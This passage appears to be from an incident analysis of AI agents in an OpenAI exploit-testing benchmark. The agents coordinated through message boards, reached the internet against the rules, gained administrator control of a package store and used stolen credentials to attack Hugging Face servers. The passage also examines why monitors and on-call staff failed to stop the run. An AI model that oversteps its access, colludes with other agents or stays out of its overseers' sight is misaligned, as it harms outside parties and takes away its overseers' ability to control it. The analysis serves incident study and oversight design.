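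A deadline for a warning is easier to suggest. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents first obtained internal data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on 11 July, and first ran their own commands there at 16:07. A warning within those eleven and a half hours would have come before the most serious part of the attack.

### Agents that stayed out

Comparison with a reference event could replace some of the missing rules if the record contained a suitable event. The record has no such event for the missing warning, because no agent warned anyone. Comparison is more promising for explaining why agents joined the attack, since some did not.

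The broadest comparison is between agents that used the board and agents that never did. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. Participation also rose with the amount of reasoning that OpenAI allowed an agent. Because OpenAI set both the tasks and the reasoning allowances, the comparison is close to an experiment. It explains fairly well how agents came to be on the board, but not why those on the board did not object.

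Among the 533 agents that were already there, at most about 50 stayed out. Wijk and colleagues quote one that interpreted another agent's datasets as malicious activity and decided to keep away. A second used stolen credentials but would not delete or restart Hugging Face's machines because it saw that as a serious ethical risk. The agent that gave up its email differs from these most obviously in that an agent had asked for consent, which gave somebody an occasion to refuse. A single case can't show that asking is what restrained the agents, so it would be worth finding out how often agents on the board asked for consent and how often they were refused.

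The motives of the agents that joined are better documented. A model tagged the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It tagged 97 with an interest in the scoring program, 25 with an assignment from another agent, and 21 with a wish to help the group; some agents got more than one tag. The agents that stayed out had the same kind of task and may have been just as interested in the scoring program. Without the same tags for them, an investigator can't tell whether that interest made any difference. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the tags closely.

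A proper comparison would use the fact that OpenAI gave many agents identical tasks. The investigator could take each agent that stayed out, find one with the same task that joined, and compare what the two had read on the board up to the moment they parted. If the agents that joined had usually just received a direct assignment, or had seen proof that the method worked, that would be a real finding. Three things would weaken it:

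- "Took part" covers everything from running commands on Hugging Face's servers to searching the web for leaked credentials, and some agents took part only briefly.
- An agent that ended early, or whose transcript is cut off, would look the same as one that declined.
- Two copies that read the same messages can still act differently by chance, and nobody can now rerun the main model to find out how often.

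Even a perfect comparison would explain only why some agents did not join the attack. An agent that refuses to join but says nothing does not stop the other 700 from continuing.

### The people and monitors that did not stop the run

No person or automatic monitor stopped the agents either. Wijk and colleagues had agreed with OpenAI not to cover its safeguards or response, so the evidence comes from OpenAI's report of August 2026. The press accounts are based on the same report, so they don't independently confirm it.

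The report describes four occasions on which somebody or something might have intervened.

| Date | What happened | Why it did not end the matter |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and saw agents reach the internet against the rules | No alarm followed |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using a message board to move through the network | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
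| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the package store | Responders rebuilt the store and blocked the routes they had found, and testing resumed on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | Agents set up a new board and attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July |

The Stack's *OpenAI released the full Hugging Face report* emphasises the first of these, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises the second.

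This absence is much easier to explain than the agents' silence, because people had duties and somebody made a decision on 27 June that left a record. That decision is an event, so an investigator can start from it and ask what the staff knew. But the explanation stops there because OpenAI does not give their reasons.

The June decision may also matter less than it seems. The run that on-call staff allowed to continue was not the one that attacked Hugging Face. A week later, responders went further than stopping a run and took the whole store offline. The rebuild erased the old board, but agents had a new one by 8 July. The research model had been in training while earlier boards existed, which according to OpenAI probably made the idea of a board more obvious to it. So stopping the June run would not by itself have prevented the attack, though it might have if it had led somebody to ask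 why the agents kept building boards.

Nobody with the authority to ask seems to have had all the evidence. The responders of 27 June knew about the message board, but OpenAI writes that its existence and significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" at the time of the repairs in early July. The evidence was divided within the company, as it is when one agent holds the payment and another holds the register.

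During the attack itself, the explanation is mostly that no suitable monitor was running. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models ran with reduced safeguards because the test was meant to measure their full ability. OpenAI already had programs that checked models' reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it used them mainly to monitor its staff's use of coding agents, not research runs like these.

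OpenAI claims that the monitor it now uses would have caught the first relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before the breach. The timing is plausible, since about 60 hours passed between the first message on a new board and the first data from a Hugging Face server. But OpenAI expanded the monitor after the incident, when it knew what to look for, and it gives no figure for false alarms. That figure matters with tens of thousands of agents running, because staff who receive many false pages learn to dismiss them.

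An alert also has to lead to action, and the one on 27 June did not. Under OpenAI's new procedure, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. The company is also working on a way to end a test automatically when nobody answers. A missing response then becomes an event that the system can act on, much like the overdue payment check.

How much the agents' silence mattered depends on how the on-call staff would have responded to a warning. If one warning would have ended the attack, each of the 1,200 silent agents has responsibility 1 for the attack continuing. If the staff had treated an agent's warning as they treated the alert in June, a hundred warnings might have changed nothing, and the agents' responsibility would be close to zero. Under the new rule, a single credible warning should be enough if an agent has somewhere to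 send it.
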